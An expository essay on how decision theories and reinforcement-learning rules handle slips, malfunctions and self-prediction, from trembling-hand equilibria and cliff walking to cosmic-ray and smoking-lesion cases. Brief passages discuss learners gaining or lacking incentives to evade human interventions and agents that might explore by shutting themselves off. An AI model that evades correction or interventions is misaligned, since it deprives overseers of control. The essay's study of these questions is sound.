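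Suppose two climbers each own half of a rope, and the halves are useless apart. Each decides whether to bring her half. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row climber's payoff and the second is her partner's.

| | Partner brings half | Partner leaves half |
|---|---|---|
| Brings half | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leaves half | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If both partners bring their halves of the rope, that is an equilibrium. If both leave them at home, that is also an equilibrium, since neither gains by bringing half a rope alone. But if there is a 1% chance that the partner packs her half by mistake, bringing the other half is worth 0.01 and leaving it is worth 0. Bringing it is better at any chance above zero, so the second equilibrium disappears.

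In Selten's test, trembling-hand perfection, each player has some chance of playing every strategy by mistake, and these chances shrink towards zero. An equilibrium passes if, for at least one way of shrinking them, each player's strategy remains a best reply to the others' play, mistakes included, at every step.

Selten's test considers mistakes as their probability approaches zero, so it can miss the effect of a fixed slip rate. Suppose carrying half a rope lowers a climber's payoff by 0.05. If both climbers leave their halves, neither has reason to change as long as her partner's chance of a mistake is below 5%, so the equilibrium now passes the test. But if one climber packs her half by mistake 10% of the time, bringing the other half gives her partner an expected payoff of 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.05, and leaving it is no longer best. Similarly, the ledge is the right decision as the risk of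 a gust approaches zero, but that doesn't help a walker who faces a risk of 5%.

The mistakes in Selten's model are also independent of one another. Suppose instead that, in the game without the carrying cost, the only possible mistake is that a porter occasionally packs both halves. The partner's half then turns up only when the porter has packed the climber's half too, whatever she decided. She gains nothing by deciding to bring hers, so the equilibrium in which both leave their halves survives. A gust that hits two people on a ledge at once can also cause linked mistakes.

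Selten treats even one player's mistakes at different moves as independent, which matters when a crossing takes many steps. Suppose a walker faces ten exposed steps, each with a 0.5% chance of a fall. If the falls are independent, she has a 4.9% chance of falling somewhere and should go inland. If a single wind determines whether she falls, so that she would be thrown at the first step or not at all, the risk is 0.5% and she should take the ledge.

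### Learning beside a cliff

So far, the walker has known her own slip rate. A reinforcement learning agent must estimate what its actions are worth from the rewards that follow them. Its learning rule determines whether those estimates allow for slips.

The standard illustration is the cliff-walking task in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent moves across a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The squares between these corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move, or 100 if it steps into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It usually makes the move it currently rates best, but one time in ten it picks a direction at random so that it keeps exploring.

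Sutton and Barto compare two learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each square s and move a, which estimates the total reward to come after making that move there. After every move, the agent shifts the entry part of the way towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × (the highest entry for the next square)
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × (the entry for the move the agent actually makes next)

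Here γ is a discount on later rewards, which is 1 in this task.

An agent trained by Q-learning learns to walk right along the cliff edge, the shortest route at 13 moves. It sometimes steps off at random, which lowers its estimated value for moving down from that square. But the Q-learning target uses only the value of the best move from each square, so the fall does not lower the value of being beside the cliff. Sarsa's target includes the random moves, so the squares along the edge get lower values and the agent learns a longer route further up the grid.

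While the random moves continue, the agent earns more on Sarsa's route. A random move occurs one time in ten and goes down one time in four, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% risk of a fall. Over the ten squares that border the cliff, the agent falls on roughly a fifth of trips. But if the designer phases out the random moves, both methods arrive at the edge route. Q-learning estimates what each square would be worth if the agent no longer slipped, while Sarsa's estimates include the risk of slipping.

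### Recording the decision or the act

The random moves in the cliff task come from the agent's own exploration, but a faulty motor could have the same effect. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) treats both in one model. It starts from a Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement-learning problem. This consists of sets of states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. The agent follows a policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

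They add to this a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. If nothing interferes, P_A equals the policy's own probabilities. Otherwise, the agent's actions follow P_A instead of the policy it decided on.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, if it keeps trying every action in every state, converges on the policy that would be best if nothing interfered. The result for Sarsa depends on which "next action" its target uses. If the target uses an action drawn from the policy, which they call Virtual Sarsa, the result is the same as for Q-learning. If it uses the action that was executed, which they call Empirical Sarsa, the agent allows for slips at later steps but not at the step it is deciding on. Evolution strategies, which try whole policies and favour those that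 get the most reward, allow for slips at both.

A longer version of the ledge example shows how these rules can give different results. Suppose that once on the ledge, the walker can walk upright and reach the hut for a reward of 10, or crawl and reach it for 9. There is a 5% chance that a gust throws her off if she is upright, but none if she crawls. A learner that records each result under the executed act will assign 10 to walking upright, 9 to crawling and -90 to falling, so it never counts the falls against the decision to walk upright.

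| Learning rule | At the fork | On the ledge | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | takes the ledge | walks upright | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | takes the path | would walk upright | 8 |
| Evolution strategies | takes the ledge | crawls | 9 |

With Empirical Sarsa, the learner correctly predicts that it will be thrown off 5% of the time, so it avoids the ledge. But it doesn't learn that crawling would make the ledge the best route. The equations that define what Empirical Sarsa should converge to also sometimes have no solution, and the proof that it converges covers only the cases where one exists.

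Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a task in which an agent can damage its own control. As the agent crosses a grid towards a goal, it can drink a bottle of whisky. The whisky brings a small immediate reward, but afterwards random moves, mostly away from the goal, often replace the ones the agent selects. After 100 million training steps in each of 15 runs, the agents trained by Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa headed for the whisky, while those trained by Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa had valued the whisky as if the agent's selected moves would still be carried out after drinking. The results also matter for human supervision, because a learner that leaves interventions out of its estimates has no incentive to evade them.

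A designer can make Q-learning account for slips by recording the action the agent selected, instead of the one carried out, and treating the disturbance as part of how the world responds. Drinking the whisky then leads to a state in which the agent's selections work badly, so the agent learns to avoid the whisky. In the same way, a walker who counts her falls as results of deciding to walk upright will find that this decision is worth 5 on average and will crawl instead. The lesson from the dispute over what counts as an option therefore applies to learning too. This way of recording actions works only if the disturbance depends on what the agent selects in its present state, and not on other features of its policy.

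An agent may also not know which act it performed. Delgrande and Levesque's *A Formal Account of Nondeterministic and Failed Actions* gives a logic that records both the actions an agent intended and the actions it executed. Each action that might replace an intended one has a whole number that measures how surprising the replacement would be, with 0 for no surprise. For instance, an agent knows that a light is on, tries to flip the switch twice and finds the light off. Two successful flips would have a surprise of 0 but would leave the light on. One failure has a surprise of 1 and fits what the agent sees, so the agent concludes that one of the flips failed. It could not reason this way without the record of what it intended. These numbers are coarser than probabilities, so the walker could not use them to judge whether a gust is more than 2% likely.

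### Training against disturbance

Recording decisions lets a learner find out about the slips it meets in training. Action-robust reinforcement learning goes further by adding disturbances during training so that the agent can cope with them later. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined two versions of the problem. In the probabilistic version, an adversary takes over with probability α at each step and performs the worst possible action. In the noisy version, the agent always executes a mixture, (1 - α) × its own action + α × the adversary's. The first resembles a sudden push and the second a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot heavier than its designers thought.

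In both versions, the agent seeks the policy with the best result against the most harmful adversary. This can be more cautious than maximising expected utility. Suppose the chance of a gust is 3%, but half of all gusts push the walker back onto the path and the other half throw her into the sea. Deciding on the ledge then has an expected utility of 0.97 × 10 + 0.015 × 8 + 0.015 × (-90) = 8.47, which is better than the path. If an adversary controlled the gusts, every one would throw her into the sea, and the ledge would be worth only 7. However, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) states the worst-case criterion with an upper limit on the adversary's probability of taking control, so she could apply it without knowing the exact chance of a gust.

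Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots together with an adversary. They chose their settings on a one-legged hopping robot, applied the same settings to other robots, and tested the robots with random disturbances and changed body weights. In most of the tasks, both versions of this training did better than ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot. In pole balancing, however, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that too strong an adversary may keep the agent from learning the task.

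A later comparison casts doubt on the gains in calm conditions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) reran the 2019 methods, training each at least ten times, and reported the better of the two in every test. On a simulated four-legged robot without disturbance, ordinary training scored 5,548 and the better 2019 method scored 705. On a two-legged runner, the scores were 9,745 and 1,461. Nie and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the older ones well, but losses this large are hard to explain by poor tuning alone.

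In their own method, which uses no separate adversary, the agent learns to estimate two values for each action: its ordinary value, and its value if every later action is shifted, within a fixed limit, in the most damaging direction. Training gives the two roughly equal weight. The four-legged robot scored 6,228 in calm conditions and 2,853 under the strongest attack, compared with 5,548 and 719 after ordinary training. No policy can beat the best one for calm conditions in those conditions, so ordinary training must have failed to find it. Practice with disturbances must have helped the agent find a better policy than ordinary training did.

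Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, measured more directly how much performance is lost in exchange for robustness. They first trained policies on recordings of undisturbed expert movement, then trained them further in a simulator with faults that strengthened or weakened the force at each joint by up to 30%, or 50% for the four-legged robot. A search procedure picked the most harmful faults. The learner stored the action it had intended along with the disturbed result, a kind of record that lets a relative of Q-learning take slips into account. The scores are averages over five training runs, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

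| Simulated robot | Before extra training: no fault | Before: worst fault | After extra training: no fault | After: worst fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 111.1 | 13.7 | 84.3 | 83.5 |
| Two-legged runner | 96.6 | 12.1 | 89.7 | 55.3 |
| Four-legged walker | 119.9 | -21.0 | 130.0 | 91.6 |

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how likely a fault is, just as the walker's route depends on the chance of a gust. If we treat the scores as utilities, the hopper loses 26.8 points without a fault and gains 69.8 with the worst one, so it breaks even when 28% of its outings have such a fault. The runner breaks even at about 14%, and the four-legged walker gains in both conditions. Ayabe and colleagues reduced the loss by making faults more frequent when the robot was improving and less frequent when it was getting worse. After three times as much extra training, the hopper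 scored 97.5 without a fault and 81.5 with the worst one.

A robot can also estimate which of its joints are failing. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of the commanded force that the joint delivers. A neural network estimates these values from the robot's last ten observations and commands, and the policy uses the estimates to shift work to the stronger joints.

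Zhang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with training on weakened joints but without the health estimates, averaging over three training runs. On flat ground, a simulated version of the two-legged robot Cassie scored 14.9 with ordinary training, 16.9 after practice with weak joints and 52.1 when it also had the estimates. With the same three methods, a robot arm with weakened joints stacked blocks successfully 12.2%, 11.1% and 27.4% of the time. Practice with damage did little unless the robot also had estimates of which joints were damaged, much as the forecast was worth more to the walker than the rope. These tests were all simulations in which the network could learn from the true health values, and a real robot may fail in ways that a simple multiplier does not capture.

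The value of the walker's rope depended on whether it would hold in the wind, and a robot's safeguards can also fail along with the rest of the robot. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a training method in which recovery actions interrupt the main policy. In one test, random noise disturbed every action of a simulated two-legged runner, including the recovery actions. Over ten training runs, the runner fell an average of 164 times without noise and 182 times at a noise level of 0.05, a small difference given how widely the runs varied. At 0.10, the average rose to 388 falls and the reward dropped from 4,609 to 2,813. At 0.20, where the noise was about as large as the recovery actions themselves, the average reached 1,659 falls.

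## Acts that would happen only by accident

The risk of a slip counts against a decision that carries that risk. A possible malfunction can also distort the value of an act that the agent does not expect to do. Suppose an agent is sure that it will not do A. To evaluate A, it has to suppose that it does A, and it may believe that it could do A only if it had malfunctioned. It then includes the malfunction in what it supposes, which makes A look worse than it is.

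The difficulty is clearest for EDT, which values an act by the agent's credences conditional on it. The probability of an outcome O given an act A is P(O and A) / P(A). If the agent is certain that it will not do A, this is 0 divided by 0, so A's value is undefined. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out that this would happen to a deterministic program with an accurate enough description of itself and its surroundings. Only one act will occur, and the description gives every other act a probability of zero. If the agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, the values are defined but may still not be sensible.

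### The cosmic ray

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act. It will take the best act only if it is hit by cosmic rays, which can corrupt a computer's circuits. Conditional on taking the best act, the agent would have damaged circuits and would pay a large sum to be reset.

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Let A be worth 10 and B be worth 5. A ray hits the agent one time in a million, always makes it do A, and does damage that costs 8. Without a hit, the agent does B. EDT therefore gives these values:

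A = 10 - 8 = 2

B = 5

The agent does B and misses out on 5 points that it could have had with no downside. Its belief that only a damaged agent would do A is true, because it always does B when undamaged. If it checked its records, it would find that it had been damaged every time it did A.

Even if the chance of a ray is one in a trillion, A is still worth 2, because EDT considers only the cases in which A happens, and all of them involve a ray. If a ray caused only a fraction q of those cases, A would be worth 10 - 8q, which is more than 5 when q is below 62.5%. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million, and the agent gives itself the same chance of doing A for ordinary reasons. Then q is about 50% and A is worth 6, so the agent does A. Once it expects to do A routinely, it values A at almost 10. Whether the agent expects to choose A or to do it only because of a ray, that expectation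 leads it to act as expected.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a version with two paths. You almost always go left, and you would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged your circuits, in which case you would be insane and many other things would go badly. They comment that if you always go left because of this reasoning, you have made a mistake. This kind of error does harm only when the dismissed act is the better one. Someone about to take $10 rather than $5 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is absurd, but she still takes the larger amount.

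### Cutting an act off from its causes

CDT avoids the mistake by supposing an intervention, which sets the act from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two theories so that they differ in a single term. Let a be the act, e what the agent then experiences, and s a hidden state that may influence both:

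- **EDT:** P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)
- **CDT:** P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

Here do(a) stands for the intervention, and the sum runs over the hidden states. In the cosmic-ray case, the hidden state is whether a ray has hit. EDT uses the probability of a hit given A, which is 1, while CDT uses the overall probability, which is one in a million. Under CDT, the expected damage is 0.000008 points for either act, so A is worth almost 10, B almost 5, and the agent does A.

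However, it is sometimes wrong to suppose an intervention on the act. Doing so removes the ray, which should not count, but if the act is "the walker crosses the ledge", it also removes the gust, which should count.

Schwarz describes a case in which both EDT and CDT fail. You will receive a reward if you close your eyes unintentionally and a punishment if you close them intentionally. You can't make yourself close them unintentionally, so you sensibly decide to keep them open. Given that decision, if your eyes do close, it is most likely by accident, and you get the reward. Closing your eyes therefore has a high expected utility under EDT. It also has a high expected utility under CDT, because if your eyes were to close, it would probably be unintentional. Cutting the act off from your intention makes the problem worse, because an unintentional eye-closing earns the reward.

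The options to compare are deciding to close your eyes and deciding not to. If closing them by accident earns a reward of 10, closing them intentionally brings a punishment of -10, and they close by accident one time in a thousand, then deciding to close them is worth about -10 and deciding not to is worth 0.01. Schwarz also uses the case to support his Maximality condition, under which no option may entail another. If a list contained both "closing my eyes" and "intentionally closing my eyes", the first could rank best because it includes closing them by accident.

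How an act comes about can also affect its value. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that may overheat, and whose acts take different amounts of computation. Suppose that working out how to do A produces heat that lowers A's value by 7, to 3, which makes B better. A model that treats the act as a single variable set from outside leaves out the circuits that produced the act, and so leaves out the heat. Soares and Fallenstein think a more detailed causal model could probably handle this, though they say it isn't yet obvious how. The heat and the ray both occur before the act, but the agent needs to count the heat and ignore the ray, because choosing A makes the agent hotter and doesn't make a ray any more likely.

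Defenders of CDT also see the difficulty. *Why would you do that?*, a blog post that treats the supposed counterexamples to CDT as unconvincing, still expresses concern about what exactly the theory should say. CDT requires an agent to consider how good the world would be if she made a certain choice, and someone has to specify what changes under that supposition and what stays the same.

### Conditioning on the decision

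If the problem comes from supposing that the agent performs an act, an evidentialist can instead suppose that the agent decides to perform it. Whether this solves the cosmic-ray problem depends on where the ray strikes.

Suppose the ray strikes the motors that move the agent's body, so that the body does A whatever the agent decided. Doing A is then a sign of damage, but deciding on A is not. Deciding on A has a value of almost 10 and deciding on B a value of almost 5, so EDT recommends A. If the ray instead strikes the deliberation and makes the agent decide on A, the decision is as bad a sign as the act was, and conditioning on it gives a value of 2 again. The values in the table are rounded.

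| | Ray strikes the motors | Ray strikes the deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, conditioning on the act | A 2, B 5 | A 2, B 5 |
| EDT, conditioning on the decision | A 10, B 5 | A 2, B 5 |
| CDT, setting the decision | A 10, B 5 | A 10, B 5 |

Even the success with the motors depends on the further assumption that the agent could decide on A in the ordinary way. If it is sure that it will decide on B, it may again think that only a fault could make it decide otherwise. Mullen's case of Brenda, who may be struck dead just before she decides, raised a similar problem.

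Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, also holds that decision theory concerns decisions and not acts. He argues that a decision can affect an agent's beliefs other than through the act, as when deciding on A is evidence to the agent that its circuits are damaged. He finds that in some cases an agent can bring itself to do the best act only if it updates by imaging instead of conditioning. Conditioning discards every possibility in which the supposition is false, while imaging moves the probability of each such possibility to the most similar one in which it is true. With imaging, an undamaged agent that decides on B would compare its situation with one in which it is still undamaged and decides on A, which is worth 10. This works if similarity depends more on whether the circuits are sound than on the agent's usual habits. In Schwarz's case, the most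 similar possibility in which your eyes close may well be one in which they close by accident, so imaging on the act would give the wrong result.

### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed another use for the gap between decision and act. In 1983, he suggested that an agent should make only decisions that are *ratifiable*. To test a decision for A, the agent supposes that she has already made it. She then asks how good it would be to do A and how good it would be to do B after all. The decision is ratifiable if doing A comes out at least as good as every alternative. In symbols, with D_A for the decision on A:

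EU(A | D_A) ≥ EU(B | D_A), for every alternative B

The right-hand side is the value of B for someone who has decided on A. It makes sense only if she could decide on A and then do B by a slip. If her body always carries out her decisions, that combination has probability zero and the test is undefined. Slips play a similar role in Selten's trembling-hand test, where small mistakes reveal how good a strategy is off the expected course of play.

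Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the agent's decision with 95% accuracy, and a slip of the hand is unrelated to the prediction. The amounts below are expected winnings in pounds.

| | Takes only the blue box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on the blue box alone | 950,000 | 951,000 |
| Has decided on both | 50,000 | 51,000 |

Someone who has decided to take only the blue box would be £1,000 better off if her hand slipped and she took both, so that decision is not ratifiable, while the decision to take both is. Jeffrey's test thus leads an evidentialist to the same choice as CDT without mentioning causes. Many evidentialists don't want this result, because they think taking only the blue box is right.

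The result also depends on whether the predictor foresees slips. If the predictor does, and so predicts the final act, the contents of the box correlate with that act whatever the agent decided. Taking the blue box alone is then worth £950,000 in both rows and taking both is worth £51,000, so only the decision to take the blue box alone is ratifiable. It is hard to see why the predictability of slips should settle what someone who doesn't slip ought to do.

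The cosmic-ray agent meets the same difficulty. When the ray strikes the motors, an agent that has decided on B can end up doing A only if a ray hits it. A is then worth 2, which is less than B, so the decision on B is ratifiable even though it is inferior. The decision on A is ratifiable too, so ratifiability does not settle the choice, and the agent must compare the two decisions directly to find that A is better.

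When the ray strikes the deliberation, the test can succeed where conditioning on the decision failed. Suppose harmless slips are also possible, such as one caused by a sticking switch. An agent that has decided on B is undamaged, so slipping into A would be worth 10 to it, and the decision on B fails. An agent that has decided on A is damaged, but A is still worth 2 to it and B only -3, so the decision on A passes. The test works because it compares the two acts under the same assumption about damage. If every slip were caused by another ray, slipping into A would be worth 2, and the decision on B would pass again and would also look better than the decision on A.

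A further objection is that an agent may have no ratifiable decision. Suppose a man knows that Death has an appointment with him in either Aleppo or Damascus, based on a reliable prediction of where he will go. If he decides on Aleppo, Death is probably waiting there, and Damascus would be better. If he decides on Damascus, the reverse holds. Soares and Fallenstein judge that attempts to fix EDT by letting an agent reconsider partway through, including Jeffrey's, have mostly failed.

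### When it is best to leave things alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes it is Better to do Nothing*, argues that no patch of this kind can give EDT everything CDT has. He sees ratifiability and the tickle defence as ways of conditioning on the source of a misleading correlation between act and outcome, but his own example has no such correlation.

You have a computer that works well most of the time but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone, for two reasons that seem obvious:

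- **Claim 1:** Leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works.
- **Claim 2:** Tinkering with it will lower that probability.

You can see this without knowing exact probabilities. But the claims conflict if EDT expresses an act's influence as the difference between conditional and unconditional probability. Suppose the computer has a 2/3 chance of getting through a week without freezing if you leave it alone, and a 40% chance if you tinker. If there is a 10% chance that you will tinker, the unconditional probability is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. Leaving it alone then raises the probability from 0.64 to 0.67, contrary to Claim 1. The same holds for other numbers, because the unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones, so if some acts are below it, another has to be above it.

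CDT doesn't have this problem, because Vassend can start from the probabilities for the computer by itself and count leaving it alone as not intervening. He adds that people who treat every decision as an intervention tend to overlook this. The walker's balance is an example of the kind of mechanism he has in mind. Suppose gusts push her left or right equally often, and her reflexes, if she leaves them alone, lean her the correct way 90% of the time. If she overrides them and decides in advance to lean left, she will be correct only half the time, because her posture no longer depends on the gust.

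Vassend's proof requires only that some set of act probabilities would fit an agent's other credences, so the agent doesn't need to have credences about her own acts. For example, a student who thinks she has a 20% chance of passing whether or not she studies cannot reasonably be 90% confident of passing, whatever she thinks she will do.

The proof has a gap, however, because it multiplies each inequality by the probability of an interfering act, and so needs at least one such act to have a probability above zero. Vassend takes conditional probabilities as basic, so they can exist even for acts of probability zero. Someone certain to leave the computer alone could therefore accept both claims under EDT. This is little help to someone who is still deciding. Once she is certain, her credences about tinkering concern an act she is sure she will not do, and they may assume a malfunction, as the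 cosmic-ray agent's credences about A do.

Evidentialists can also reject Claim 1 and say that learning you will leave the computer alone is mildly good news about it. EDT then still recommends leaving it alone. Vassend objects that such an evidentialist can't simply rely on the computer's track record. If it has frozen about once every three weeks, the natural credence that it will get through the next week is 2/3, but her credence must also take into account how likely she is to tinker with it. However, the record presumably comes from weeks in which nobody tinkered, so she can use 2/3 as the probability *given* that she leaves it alone, which is the number her decision needs.

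She might also add her act to the causal diagram and choose conditional probabilities that match the effects of intervening. Vassend objects that if EDT may use causal knowledge this freely, it can match any verdict of CDT, and the two theories hardly differ. The computer example seems to support this objection better than it supports the claim that EDT can't handle the case. EDT can recommend the right act, but it is hard to justify the probabilities it uses without talking about causes.

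### Agents that predict themselves

Everitt and colleagues build self-prediction into the agent from the start. They model the agent as part of the world that computes it, so its acts both influence the world and provide evidence about it. Looking at pictures of cats, for example, may be a way of procrastinating and also a sign that the air in the room is bad. The agent's model of the world includes a probability for each of its own acts, and they require all of these to be above zero so that the agent can condition on any act. They accept that this doesn't match the fixed policy the agent actually follows. They also allow that the environment may alter the agent's program, so that it does something other than what it planned.

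When the agent has several choices to make, EDT can take two forms. *Action-evidential* decision theory conditions on the next act alone, and *policy-evidential* decision theory conditions on the agent's whole plan for the future. They agree when only one choice remains, but they disagree in a longer version of the cosmic-ray case. Suppose that today the agent can give up 1 point for insurance against the damage. Tonight it will learn whether a ray has hit it, and tomorrow it will choose between A and B. Its model still implies that an undamaged agent almost never does A. But by tomorrow it will know whether it is damaged, so doing A will no longer be evidence of damage, and it will do A for the extra 5 points.

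Under the action-evidential rule, buying insurance is no evidence about rays, so the agent doesn't buy it and saves its point. Under the policy-evidential rule, the agent also conditions on its plan to do A tomorrow. In its model, that plan is a nearly certain sign of damage, so it buys insurance it almost certainly doesn't need. CDT has only one extension to a series of choices, because it never treats the agent's present or future acts as evidence about the hidden state.

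In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) develop agents that hold beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own acts along with everything else, and its acts can give it evidence about similarly built agents, so its reasoning follows EDT. If the true universe is among those it considers, its predictions converge on the truth.

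An agent can correctly predict everything that happens and still have false beliefs about acts it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when several of their agents interact, the agents approach a state in which each one's policy is approximately the best given its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. The cosmic-ray agent seems to satisfy a similar condition, because B is the best act given its beliefs and nothing it observes while doing B contradicts them.

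Self-knowledge causes a stranger error in agents that reason by proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". The agent takes the $5 if the program finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time to search, the program finds such a proof, so the agent takes the $5.

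To see why, let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its first part is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. So a proof of P exists, and the agent takes the 5 because it has proved that taking the 10 would get it nothing.

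The same problem can arise when an agent reasons about something other than itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a program that always outputs "low", where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. Since the program provably never outputs "medium", and a false condition implies anything, one can prove that if it outputs "medium", it earns 3. A procedure that searches for proofs may therefore report "medium" as the best choice. FDT, which asks what would follow if a decision algorithm gave a different output, also needs some way to exclude such proofs.

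Uncertainty is not enough to exclude them, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between $5 and $10 can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case. A more direct remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take an action takes a different one. Garrabrant says in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018) that, given enough time, an agent with this rule will prove that taking the 5 gets it 5 and taking the 10 gets it 10. The rule has to cover everything that follows from the agent's proofs. Otherwise the agent might never prove "I take the 5" but prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and fall into the same loop.

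### Acting at random

The chicken rule keeps an agent from being certain of its act. A related remedy, *epsilon-exploration*, has the agent try the alternatives, taking each available act at random with some small probability, as the learners in the cliff-walking task did. If the cosmic-ray agent does A at random 1% of the time, rays cause only about one in 10,000 instances of A. The expected damage given A falls to about 0.0008 points, so EDT values A at almost 10. The agent will also learn from experience that A usually does no harm.

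Exploring at random differs from telling the agent that it might do A, because, as Garrabrant notes, an agent that never explores would have no justification for that uncertainty. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. If it could tell beforehand that it was not about to explore, it would evaluate A for that case and again conclude that only a cosmic ray could make it do A. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing exploration by having the agent take a different act whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

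Random acts can be dangerous. A walker who randomly tries the ledge one day in a hundred, with a 5% risk of a fall, can expect to fall once in 2,000 days, and she may not be able to learn from the fall. Garrabrant gives the example of an agent that explores by shutting itself off. He suggests an agent could explore extremely rarely and learn instead by simulating worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. But this works only if the rest of the world does not respond to what the agent does in those simulations.

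A truly random source would let an evidential agent reason causally. Suppose the agent has random bits that are connected to the world only through its act. It can compare "the bits make me explore, and I do A" with "the bits make me explore, and I do B". In this comparison, A is no longer evidence of a ray or of anything else. Garrabrant observes that conditioning on such bits is basically the same as intervening to change the agent's act, which is how CDT evaluates an act.

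The agent then learns what happens when it does A at random, which may differ from what happens when it does A for a reason. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's program, and wants someone who would not steal even if she could get away with it. A single random theft may benefit the applicant, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing an anomaly. But an applicant who steals because she has concluded that stealing benefits her is the kind of person the interviewer wants to reject.

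In Garrabrant's version of matching pennies, an agent and a predictor each pick heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to pick heads but not which side it will pick, and always picks the side that the agent is less likely to pick. Suppose the agent picks tails 99% of the time and picks heads the other 1% to explore. The predictor picks heads every time, so the agent loses whenever it picks tails and wins whenever it explores. If the agent concludes that heads is the better choice and starts to pick heads 99% of the time, the predictor will pick tails, and the agent will still lose 99% of its games.

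## When an outside cause reaches the decision itself

A brain injury that dulls the walker's fear of heights affects where she walks by changing which route she chooses, not by physically moving her. Her decision is therefore evidence about her own condition. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should take that evidence into account.

### The smoking lesion

In the standard example, we imagine that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version, in which Susan is debating whether to smoke. She believes that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both.

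Suppose 20 people in every 100 have the lesion. Of these, 16 smoke, and so do 16 of the other 80. Half of the people with the lesion get cancer, and nobody else does. Susan values the pleasure of smoking at 10 and cancer at -100, so having the lesion lowers her total by 50 points on average.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | -40 | 10 |
| Don't smoke | -50 | 0 |

Half of smokers have the lesion, but only 4 of the 68 non-smokers (about 6%) do. EDT uses these two figures, which make smoking worth -15 and not smoking about -3, so under EDT Susan should not smoke. CDT uses the overall figure of 20% whether or not she smokes, because smoking cannot cause the lesion. Smoking is then worth 0 and not smoking -10, so under CDT she should smoke. In some versions, such as the one in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), smoking may also cause cancer. CDT includes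 that risk, and with these numbers Susan should then smoke only if smoking adds less than 10 percentage points to her chance of cancer.

So far, nothing explains how the lesion causes people to smoke. Suppose it gives them a craving, so that the tickle defence applies, and suppose half of the people with the craving have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Then once Susan notices the craving, smoking is worth -15 to her and not smoking -25 under both EDT and CDT, so she should smoke according to either theory.

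Ellery Eells extended the defence to people who feel no craving. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that he thought a common cause can influence an agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what she believes and wants, her act therefore tells her nothing more about the lesion. The same reasoning leads Eells's evidentialist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The Alignment Forum entry *smoking lesion* therefore says that only "naive" EDT advises against smoking. But *When to take one box, when to take two* reports the objection that someone who can sense the craving isn't in a real smoking lesion problem, because her case can't help decide between EDT and CDT.

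EDT and CDT can still give different advice if the lesion changes how people reason, since there may then be no craving to notice. If the lesion makes people more likely to follow CDT, then Susan's concluding that she should smoke is a sign that she has it. EDT again values smoking at -15 and advises against it, while CDT still recommends it. However, *When to take one box, when to take two* rejects as absurd the idea of a lesion that works by promoting a decision rule. The statistics come from smokers in general, most of whom have never heard of the lesion. EDT and CDT give different advice only to people who know about it, so making the other people follow CDT would not make them smoke.

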